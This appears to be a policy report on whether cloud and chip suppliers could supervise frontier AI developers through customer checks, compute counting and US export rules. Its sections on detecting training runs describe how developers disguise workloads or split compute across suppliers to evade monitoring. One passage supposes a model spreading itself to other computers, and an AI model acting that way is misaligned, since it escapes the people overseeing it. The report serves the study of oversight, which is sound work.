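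Governments can restrict gatekeepers and can also require them to enforce rules. In 2025, Utah and Texas passed laws requiring app stores to check users' ages. Opponents challenged the Texas law in court.

### The Hollywood Production Code

Film producers needed the big city cinemas, and the major studios owned many of them. Koppes writes in *Show Stoppers* that the studios' chains had about 20% of American cinemas but earned 50% to 80% of the revenue. From 1934, the studios' trade association required each film to have a seal from its Production Code Administration, which reviewed scripts and finished films for morally objectionable material. Members agreed to pay a $25,000 fine if one of their cinemas showed a film without a seal.

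Independent producers needed the seal too. *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), a US government study, concluded that a major independent film without the seal would fail financially, because none of the 2,800 cinemas controlled by the large companies could show it.

The studios wanted to avoid government censorship. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that states could censor films, and several states and cities had censorship boards. In 1922 Will Hays, the head of the trade association, campaigned against a proposed board in Massachusetts, and voters rejected it by 563,173 to 208,252. But the studios' own standards were weak. They adopted a written code in 1930, then released a series of daring films because the Depression had reduced cinema attendance. A studio that disagreed with a reviewer could appeal to a jury of executives from other studios, who knew they might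 soon want the same leniency for their own films.

By 1934 the studios faced Catholic boycotts, alarming claims about films' effects on children, and calls for a federal censor. They responded by creating the Production Code Administration and abolishing the jury. Federal censorship never came. Koppes argues that the stricter system also helped the studios by preventing any one of them from gaining an advantage with more scandalous films.

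The Code depended on the studios' control of cinemas, which the Supreme Court ruled against in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948). *Antitrust Rulings Force Film Studios to Divest Theaters* (La Croix, 2023) explains that the studios had to sell their cinemas, although this took about a decade. Films without a seal could then get first-run screenings, according to *The Decline of the Code*. In 1953 the producer Otto Preminger released *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal and made money.

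Other changes also weakened the Code. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that films had free-speech protection, which made government censorship a less credible threat. Television and foreign films were also taking audiences. The industry replaced the Code with age ratings in 1968.

### Card networks and lawful merchants

Card networks also restrict some lawful businesses. Visa and Mastercard stopped payments to Pornhub in December 2020, after a newspaper column reported that the site hosted videos of rape and child abuse. Mastercard then required adult sites to verify the age and identity of everyone shown. The rule targeted illegal material, but pressure from payment companies has also affected lawful material.

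In July 2025 the online game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games after campaigners wrote to payment companies. Steam's owner, Valve, said its payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to Mastercard's brand. Mastercard said it hadn't required any restrictions. The chain of contracts between these companies made it hard to tell who had decided what.

Legislators have mostly not written these restrictions into law. In the United States, the constitution's protection of free speech would prevent Congress from banning much of the material they cover. States have legislated on a narrower question, whether card networks should use a separate merchant code for gun shops. In 2023, California required the code and Florida banned its use.

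### Which conditions favour which outcome?

| Case | Visible crisis | Standard easy to check | Private controller wanted a law | Competitors complained | Government could do the job | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship classification | Yes | Mostly | It gained work from one | Not a major factor | Often not | Law adopted the rules and relied on the societies |
| Clearing House | Yes | Partly | Bankers wanted reform on their own terms | Not a major factor | Not until it built a central bank | Public body took over emergency lending |
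| Card security | Yes | Partly | Some card issuers did | Not a major factor | Limited expertise | Law in three states by 2010 |
| App stores | No | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes | Law restrained the gatekeeper |
| Production Code | Yes | No | No | Yes, about cinemas | Yes | Stayed private, then collapsed |
| Lawful merchants | Sometimes | No | No sign of it | Not a major factor | Limited by free-speech law | Stayed mostly private |

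A crisis doesn't reliably produce a law. The studios responded to one in 1934 by enforcing their private rules more strictly, which they could do because they could exclude almost anyone from the best cinemas. The Clearing House couldn't supervise the trust companies in the same way, and card issuers couldn't use the networks' contracts to recover their losses from shops. Law seems more likely when a crisis hurts people whom the private rules don't protect.

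Legislators also find it easier to adopt a rule when a court can check whether it was followed. Minnesota copied a ban on storing certain data, and a court can establish whether a shop stored it. The Production Code barred films that would lower their viewers' morals, which is much harder to test. Vague standards can still become law, though. States were censoring films long before the Code.

Complaints from competitors have led to law that limits a gatekeeper's power instead of adopting its standards. Independent cinemas in the US objected to having to buy films in packages, and Spotify objected in the EU to Apple's commission. Both eventually got much of what they asked for. In Hollywood, this also ended the industry's private censorship rule, although the antitrust case wasn't about censorship.

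It is less clear that the private controller's wishes matter. Credit unions and some banks wanted a card-security law, but California's governor vetoed it twice. New York's bankers wanted a reserve system run by bankers, and Congress passed a compromise that included public control.

A government's capacity seems to affect what form a law takes more than whether the law exists. Countries without enough ship inspectors used the staff of classification societies. The United States created a central bank because emergency lending needed more money and a wider reach than one city's banks could offer.

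### Research on when private rules become law

Researchers have studied whether private rules discourage legislation, but there doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how often private rules become law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. The researchers told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measured support for government rules. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation.

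The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. An earlier version of the study (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reported an effect only when nearly all companies took part. The difference matters for AI because rules set by cloud providers wouldn't cover developers that run their own data centres, and so might do little to reduce demand for a law.

Other experiments, on corporate practices such as cage-free eggs, suggest that a company's announcement can instead increase support for a law, perhaps because it persuades people that the issue needs regulating. Both kinds of experiment measure what people say they want, which is weak evidence of what a legislature will pass.

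*Private Politics and Public Regulation* approaches the question with a mathematical model of companies, activists and a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. The model doesn't predict how long a delay would last in a particular industry.

On the wider question of which problems private rules can solve, Grabs, Auld and Cashore observe in *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* that scholars with access to the same evidence have reached widely different conclusions.

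### Why these cases can't give a rate

Four of the six cases led to some kind of law, but that share isn't a reliable estimate of how often private control becomes law, because people are more likely to write about a private rule that changed the law than one that disappeared. Suppose 200 industries had such rules and 10 of the rules became law. If historians wrote about 8 of those 10 but only 4 of the other 190, the rate among the cases they covered would be 67% (8 ÷ 12), while the true rate would be 5% (10 ÷ 200).

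A study can also undercount the private rules that become law. Some may have become law so completely that people have forgotten their private origins, and others may need more time. Classification societies existed for more than a century before Parliament fixed the position of the load line, so a study that ended in 1850 would have counted them as purely private.

US government agencies have written thousands of private technical standards into their regulations, partly because a 1996 law requires them to use such standards where practical. Calculating how often agencies adopt the standards they consider would also require knowing how many they rejected. Many of the adopted standards come from organisations that control no essential input, so they provide little evidence about supplier leverage.

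The card-security laws offer a better comparison, because every US state could have adopted the same standard after the same breach. By 2010, only three of the 50 had written it into law. But this evidence covers only one standard in one country, and the states weren't independent of each other. States also had less need for a law because contracts already required businesses to comply.

A better study would list private rules in force in, say, 1980 and follow all of them, including those now forgotten. It would have to distinguish laws that adopted a private rule, such as Minnesota's card law, from laws that restrained the company behind it, such as the Digital Markets Act.

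### Where the comparison with AI holds, and where it breaks

Developers with their own compute are in a similar position to the trust companies of 1907, because outside cloud providers can't supervise them. If one of these developers caused a serious accident, a government would have good reason to regulate all frontier developers directly.

Like Apple and the Hollywood studios, AI suppliers also compete with companies that depend on them. The 1940 government study found few complaints about how the Production Code Administration treated independent producers, but still questioned whether an industry group with its own interests at stake should have such control over its competitors. The same concern applies if Google or Microsoft decides whether another developer's model is safe enough to run. Competition authorities are already examining the cloud market, so a law that restrains suppliers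 may be more likely than one that adopts their rules.

The comparison is weaker when suppliers own shares in the developers. Visa doesn't usually own a large part of the shops it disciplines, and Lloyd's Register doesn't run a shipping line, but Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. Amazon could reduce the value of its stake by enforcing a safety rule against Anthropic, and could benefit from enforcing the same rule against a developer it hasn't invested in. Classification societies have a conflict of interest too, because shipowners pay them, but governments can at least choose societies that don't compete with the ships' owners.

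Cloud providers also have less reason to set a strict safety standard than marine insurers and card issuers had. Insurers lost money when a ship sank, and issuers had to replace stolen cards. If someone used a rented model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients would bear most of the harm. The cloud provider might face a lawsuit or bad publicity, but it would already have earned money from the model.

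Governments have less need for private inspectors in frontier AI, at least judging by the number of companies to inspect. The card brands deal with millions of shops, and flag states with ships around the world. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could deal with each directly if it could hire enough people who understood the technology.

Legislators would also find little to adopt in the cloud providers' standards. Minnesota was able to copy a detailed security rule that shops already had to follow, but the big cloud providers' acceptable use policies contain no comparable rule on testing frontier models.

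## How would supervision by compute suppliers work, and would it work well?

Cloud providers have no detailed safety standard for legislators to copy, but they could help enforce rules that governments write. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud providers check who is renting very large amounts of compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expanded this into a plan for suppliers to help supervise how developers train and run their models.

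Egan and Heim started with a gap in US export controls, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China but still let Chinese companies rent the same chips through the cloud. They opposed a complete ban on renting, arguing that supervised renting gives the United States more control than a sale does. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, but a government can't recall an exported chip.

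### The four roles

Heim and colleagues describe four jobs for suppliers and assess whether suppliers could do them with 2024 technology.

| Role | What the supplier does | Feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects models and data from theft | Against ordinary criminals, but not against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeping | Keeps data on who used how much compute | Yes, and suppliers already collect much of it for billing |
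| Verification | Checks the customer's identity, the type of work and the amount of compute | Probably, but not details such as which data a model learned from |
| Enforcement | Limits or stops service to customers who break the rules | Yes for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

Record keeping is mostly passive, while verification requires the supplier to compare what a customer says with what the machines are doing. For example, a developer that had trained a large model, which the law required it to report, might claim to have trained several small ones instead. The supplier could check whether the developer's chip use matched that claim, and tell the regulator if it didn't.

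Enforcement could begin before training. A law might forbid suppliers from providing enough compute for a very large model until the developer proved that it had notified the government. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes requiring suppliers to refuse large amounts of compute to anyone whose identity they haven't verified. Suppliers could also slow down a suspicious job while someone investigated, or write safety conditions into their contracts without waiting for a law.

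### Checking who the customer is

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a supplier would vet only customers buying enough compute to train a frontier model. It would collect a customer's registration documents, the names of its directors and the purpose of its work. It would also identify the beneficial owners (anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it) and check the names against government lists. Customers usually negotiate such large orders with sales staff, so the supplier would know about most of them in advance. It could catch the rest by setting alerts at 50% and 80% of the legal threshold.

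Identity checks would reveal very little about OpenAI or Anthropic, because suppliers such as Amazon already know who these customers are. They would be more useful for finding an unknown developer, or a company under sanctions hiding behind another firm. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US rule on reporting beneficial owners would make hiding harder, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025.

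The idea comes from banking, where the early results were poor. US banks had to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but regulators didn't enforce the requirement and many banks ignored it. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Customers then began splitting their cash into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring.

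### Telling training from other work

A supplier can often work out what a customer is doing without reading its code or data. Training a frontier model keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly steady rate for weeks, and the chips exchange data mostly with each other. Answering users' questions involves much more traffic with the outside world. A supplier could feed measurements of power, chip use and network traffic into a classifier, a program that sorts work into categories.

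One early classifier told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, but nobody was trying to fool it. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested what happens when customers try to hide training runs. They ran about 1,400 jobs on nine Nvidia GPU models and took nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use. About 420 jobs were training runs disguised as other work. Over five rounds, the researchers invented new disguises and then improved their classifier to catch them.

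Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises when it hadn't been trained on them. There is a physical limit to how well training can be disguised as other work, because the chip has to calculate how to improve each answer as well as produce it, and calculating the improvement takes about twice as much computing as producing the answer. A developer can hide some of this activity, but usually only by slowing its training.

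The classifier also mistook about 3% of other work for training. If a supplier checked 1,000 large jobs and 50 of them were training, it would correctly flag about 49 of those but also flag about 29 of the other 950. More than a third of its alarms would be false. The supplier could reduce false alarms by monitoring jobs for longer before reporting anyone. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which looks only at electricity use, finds that a long training run is more likely to be detected, although concealment makes this less reliable.

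These results may not hold at the frontier. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once, while a frontier developer uses many thousands. Developers also increasingly train models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the successful attempts. Much of this training consists of generating answers, so it could be harder to distinguish from ordinary use with a classifier.

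Even a perfect classifier would show only that a developer was training a model. A safety regulator would most want to know whether the model was dangerous and whether the developer had tested it properly, and the classifier couldn't show either. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which runs work in a sealed part of the chip, could eventually help. The sealed part could issue a signed statement that the developer had run a particular test, without showing the supplier the model, but the statement couldn't establish that the test was a good one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also argues that hardware-backed measurements would be harder to fake.

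Supervising models after release would be even harder. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a supplier would receive a very large number of small, automated requests instead of a few long jobs, and that checking each request would intrude much more on users' privacy.

### Counting compute

Suppliers can estimate how much computing a customer has done with a simple formula:

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time = total FLOP

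Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work actually achieves. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and uses them at 40% for 90 days:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The customer would need about 32,000 chips to reach that threshold in the same time. Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000 Nvidia H100s at 34% utilisation, but this looks too high, because the formula gives about 38,000.

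The supplier knows the number of chips and the rental time from its bills, but it has to estimate utilisation or measure it on the machines. If utilisation were 50% instead of 40%, the total in the example would rise to 3.9 × 10²⁵. The total is an upper limit for any single model, because the customer may have used the chips for several jobs. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run.

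Frontier developers now have so much compute that a supplier would learn little from simply counting how much they use. At 40% utilisation, the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days. Every frontier developer would pass a threshold based on total use, whatever it used the compute for. The supplier would need to combine the count with a classifier to estimate how much compute went into one model.

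### Splitting the work

A developer can also stay below the threshold at each supplier by splitting its computing among several. If it rents 11,000 chips from each of three suppliers on the terms in the example, each supplier counts about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the total is just over the 10²⁶ threshold.

The developer could partly train the model at one supplier and then move it to the next, which is technically easy. It could also use all three at once and have their data centres exchange updates, which has usually required very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryć, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that newer methods need much less communication and could make splitting easier to do and harder to stop.

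Honest developers such as Anthropic split their work too, so no single supplier can count all of it.

Heim and colleagues suggest setting the threshold slightly above the size of the largest existing models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten large suppliers to keep each share below the threshold. This makes evasion hard for a developer training a much larger model, but one that wanted to go only slightly over the threshold would need just two suppliers.

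Suppliers could better detect customers who split training among them if they shared information. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that suppliers send reports on large jobs to each other or to a central regulator, which could add up each customer's total compute. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can handle frontier training and that all of them verify their customers. They don't expect this to make evasion impossible, but they reason that if a developer had to spread its training over three years or more to avoid detection, the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

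Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* also argues that monitoring is manageable because so few companies can afford the necessary data centres. But to catch someone dividing 10²⁶ FLOP equally among ten suppliers, each supplier would have to report anyone who used 10²⁵, a level well below the legal threshold that many more customers would reach.

Competition law could cause problems if rival suppliers exchanged this information directly. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what suppliers may share, and a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the others. Reporting to a regulator instead would avoid much of the problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes audits of how much compute cloud providers supply to each customer, which would also help a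 regulator check the reports' accuracy.

### When should the law rely on a gatekeeper?

Some laws punish a third party for failing to prevent someone else's misconduct, which lawyers call gatekeeper liability. Reinier Kraakman, a legal scholar, set out in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when this is likely to work. He gave four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practical penalties on the wrongdoer can't deter it.
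2. The gatekeeper doesn't have enough reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Well-known developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't clearly meet the first condition. They have offices, assets and reputations to lose, so a regulator could inspect and fine them directly. Penalties might still fail if a developer expected enormous profits, or if an accident could do more damage than the company could pay for. The condition fits a secretive or foreign developer much better, because a regulator may not be able to find or punish it.

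The second condition probably holds, because a cloud provider would bear little of the harm from a dangerous model. Its reputation and any stake in the developer give it some incentive to prevent that harm, but a much weaker one than bearing all of it would.

The third condition is the hardest for supplier supervision to meet. A developer refused by one cloud provider could try another, move to a country with looser rules, or use its own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own compute. They recognise that these companies would then be supervising themselves, so they suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

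Suppliers could meet the fourth condition for counting compute, because they already have most of the data, but not for judging whether a model is safe. Making them liable for harm they can't detect might lead them to refuse innocent customers. Suppose a small AI lab would bring a supplier $10 million in profit, but the supplier sees a 1% chance that the lab's model will cause harm and leave the supplier owing $2 billion. The expected loss is $20 million, twice the profit, so the supplier would turn away a lab that is 99% likely to be harmless.

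Kraakman's conditions therefore support a fairly narrow duty, requiring suppliers to identify large customers, measure how much compute they use and report what they find. They give much less support to making suppliers responsible for how a developer's model behaves.

### Can suppliers police their own customers?

Critics can reasonably object that many suppliers also compete with developers or own shares in them. Heim and colleagues worry mainly about a supplier and developer colluding to file false reports. They propose extra outside scrutiny, licences for suppliers, and rules to keep suppliers independent enough of their customers. Independent auditors could also check the reports, but auditors chosen and paid by suppliers would have the same conflict of interest as ship classification societies.

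Enforcing a rule can also cost a supplier a lot of money. If SpaceX stopped serving Anthropic, it could lose up to $3.1 billion a month under their latest agreements, unless it quickly found another customer. The $500,000 fine that changed banks' behaviour would make no difference to a company facing that loss. Penalties for suppliers would have to be far larger, or the law could require less of them. Filing a report costs little, and a supplier that stopped service on a regulator's orders wouldn't be at a disadvantage against competitors that had to obey the same order.

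Suppliers may also lack the expertise or independence to judge frontier models. Oracle and CoreWeave know a great deal about running data centres, but they don't build frontier models. Google does, but it competes with the developers it would be judging. A government could avoid this problem by asking suppliers only for measurements and leaving safety decisions to a regulator. But Egan and Heim warn that regulators start out knowing less than the companies, which makes it harder to catch a supplier doing the job badly and easier for the industry to shape the rules. Microsoft was an early advocate of know-your-customer checks for AI, so the government might rely on advice from a company it was supposed to regulate.

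A developer would also have little protection if a supplier wrongly accused it. Losing a quarter of its capacity for two weeks could delay a new model. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, such a loss would waste about $375 million of compute if the company still had to pay for it. Heim and colleagues write that a scheme should include appeals and a chance to correct violations, but they don't say who would hear an appeal or how quickly.

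The simplest safeguard would be for suppliers to report suspected violations to a regulator, which would hear the developer's side before deciding whether to order a suspension. Suppliers could still act immediately in emergencies, such as a model spreading itself to other computers, as long as a regulator or court reviewed the decision within days.

### Privacy and the US constitution

Developers keep valuable secrets on rented machines, and cloud providers promise not to look at them. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) thinks that a US law could probably require providers to report routine facts, such as a customer's identity and how much compute it used, but that forcing them to open encrypted data would raise serious constitutional problems.

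The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches. It normally doesn't restrict a private company, but courts may treat the company as the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the authorities. Courts have also held that people lose this protection for some information they give to a business, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu expects them to treat records of compute use the same way. She argues that encrypted training data should remain protected, because the customer has tried to keep it private. Other scholars disagree about whether encryption has that effect, and the courts haven't settled the question.

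The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Businesses often have to disclose plain facts, and the size of a training run would probably count as one. Lu is more concerned about asking a supplier to decide whether a model could help criminals, because that requires judgement. She also argues that making a supplier write software to break its own encryption would be compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts could decide.

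Lu's analysis suggests that the safest law would ask suppliers to report only what they already know. But such a law could encourage suppliers to avoid learning anything awkward. US export guidance deals with a similar problem by telling companies not to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid information about a suspicious customer. A compute law could address this by requiring suppliers to keep specified usage records, which would be much less intrusive than reading a developer's files.

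Some critics object even to identity checks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a think tank's view that know-your-customer rules for cloud providers conflict with privacy law. This objection is stronger against checks on every cloud customer than against checks on the few companies that can afford frontier training. European data protection law, for example, mainly protects individuals and restricts information about companies less.

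### Should suppliers have to serve everyone?

Other people want to take away suppliers' power to choose their customers. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for applying the tools of utility regulation to AI's supply chain. One of these is a duty of neutral service, which has long required railways and telephone companies to serve customers on reasonable terms without unfairly favouring some over others. Under such a duty, a cloud provider couldn't refuse to serve Anthropic because Anthropic's models competed with the provider's own, charge it more than a similar customer or give it a worse place in the queue.

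Such a rule would protect developers from private judgements about their conduct. Before acting on Musk's warning to Anthropic, for example, SpaceX would need a reason that the law recognised. Companies' own promises of neutrality may not last when circumstances change. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that technology companies become a neutral "Digital Switzerland" in cyber conflicts, but it helped defend Ukraine's government networks after Russia's invasion in 2022, a decision many people would approve of.

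Neutrality is hard to apply when there isn't enough compute. Suppose a supplier has 5 gigawatts and two developers want 6 and 4. It could give them 3 and 2, in proportion to their orders, but then both would have a reason to ask for more than they needed. It could serve whoever ordered first, which would favour established developers, or whoever paid most, which would favour rich ones. A regulator would have to choose a rule and check that the supplier followed it. Suppliers might also build fewer data centres if they couldn't promise capacity to particular customers in advance.

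A neutrality duty could also stop a supplier from acting against a developer that was dangerous but hadn't broken any law. Supporters of supplier supervision would see this as a serious loss, at least until governments had adequate safety rules. But a supplier that is free to refuse reckless developers could also refuse its competitors, and outsiders may not be able to tell which motive was behind a refusal.

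The two proposals conflict most when suppliers set and enforce their own safety standards, but they can be compatible if the government sets the standards. A law could require a cloud provider to serve any developer that met the legal conditions and to refuse any that didn't, much as an electric company must supply its customers but can disconnect dangerous wiring. The supplier would still measure compute and report violations, but it would have much less power to decide which developers could train a model.

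## Have governments given compute suppliers legal duties over AI developers?

No government appears to have made cloud providers responsible for checking that frontier developers train their models safely. The United States requires chip sellers and some data-centre operators to check their customers, and it tightened those duties in November 2026. The purpose of these checks is to keep computing power away from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the EU who wanted safer frontier models put the duties on developers.

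### Biden's executive order and the plan for customer checks

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, covered both developers and owners of compute. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, their security and their safety tests. Companies that owned or acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. Reaching that threshold takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, depending on the numerical precision used.

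A cloud provider could have met this duty without knowing anything about its customers' work. The order separately directed the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud providers with foreign customers.

Commerce proposed those rules in January 2024. Fist's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* traces them to Biden's order and to President Trump's 2021 order on foreign hackers renting American servers. US cloud providers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer whose training run could produce a model with dangerous capabilities. Commerce could have ordered them to restrict a customer, or everyone in a particular country, for up to a year at a time.

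According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the checks wouldn't have applied if the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. The government would therefore have learned very little about OpenAI or Anthropic under the proposal. The proposal did cover cloud providers that took a stake in a foreign developer and supplied computing time as part of the deal. It might have applied to Microsoft's 2024 partnership with the French developer Mistral.

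Commerce believed that many cloud providers already collected the information the proposal required, and wanted to set a minimum for all of them. Gilbert + Tobin doubted that many did, because the list was long and included the IP address, date and time of each visit to an account. Providers would also have had to certify every year that they and their resellers were complying.

Fist noticed that the definition of a reportable model mentioned "at least tens of billions of parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but gave no threshold for training compute, which a cloud provider can estimate much more easily.

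Gilbert + Tobin expected the rules to take effect in 2024, but Commerce hadn't finished them when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and it doesn't appear to have finished them since. Trump's 2021 order could still support the identity checks, but the training reports depended on Biden's order. Revocation also ended the duty to report large clusters. In September 2024, Commerce had proposed making that a quarterly reporting requirement, but it never finalized the proposal.

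### Worldwide chip controls

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes country tiers, with 18 countries in the top one and limits on how many chips many others could receive. Data-centre operators could apply for a trusted status that made it easier to get chips. In return, they had to accept security conditions and, in some cases, limits on where they put their computing power.

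Commerce was setting conditions that companies had to meet to get chips, much as a private supplier could. It had already tried a simpler version in October 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for Commerce, describes that version in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) as a way to build "trusted ecosystems" for advanced chips.

Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. The Commerce Department announced that month that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026, along with the trusted status for data centres.

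Some customer checks survived. In May 2025, Commerce warned chip sellers that a cloud provider seeking chips to train models for Chinese companies was a red flag. In January 2026, when it set terms for selling some advanced chips to China, Commerce required the Chinese recipients to screen their own users through "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

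That condition may have had little practical effect. By May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia has since said it halted shipments of those chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, the US Commerce Department advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the cloud provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology, so Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy. Commerce changed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms.

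Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the threshold is about 750 H100s.

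Even if a restricted company used 750 H100s at 40% utilisation without a break, it would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP in Biden's order:

10²⁶ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model on that capacity alone. Such a low threshold makes sense if the aim is to deny China computing power, but a safety rule with the same threshold would cover many ordinary businesses.

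The rule gives suppliers several duties:

- Exporters must get information about a foreign data centre's customer checks and keep records of it. They have to treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign, and resolve it before they ship anything.
- They must tell buyers that later use of the chips for a restricted company could require a licence.
- Data-centre operators must get a licence themselves if they start serving restricted companies above the threshold, even if they had no part in importing the chips.
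- Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the threshold can apply to several linked data centres together, making it harder for a customer to stay below it by splitting work among them. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

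These duties can affect American developers indirectly. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also needed to use remote access to train or supply models for restricted companies. A European data centre that hosted an American developer's models might have to ask whether the developer sold them to Chinese businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve China, so the question shouldn't cause them much trouble, but the rule gives suppliers a legal reason to ask about the developers' customers.

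The rule seems not to cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exported chips and to chips whose use changes in a foreign country. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have covered foreigners renting American servers.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new powers to regulate remote access. Congress hasn't passed it. The bureau also announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027 but must comply in the meantime.

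Chip factories have similar duties over chip designers. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless the designer has approval or the factory can show otherwise. The November rule removed two ways for factories to overcome this presumption when the designer has links to China or certain other countries.

### Bills on remote access and chip location

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let Commerce require licences for remote access and punish violations, which would settle much of the doubt about the November rule (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate has its own version but hasn't passed it.

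Similar language may become law by another route, the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Congress has passed this bill every year for half a century and that, by 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip bills in it. None of the three was law yet.

The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and stop Chinese AI companies from using them remotely in overseas data centres. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added the provisions on overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues describe the ban on sales as permanent, while Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months.

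The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March, which gave the department up to a year and allowed several methods, including location signals from the chip and periodic inspections. Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, objects that inspections should be random, because a data centre operator who knew the date could move the chips. The third bill, the Match Act, covers chipmaking machines.

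Chip companies said different things in public and in private about whether tracking would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's staff had told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to the claim. At the end of November, it announced that it would require smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can track where Nvidia's chips are.

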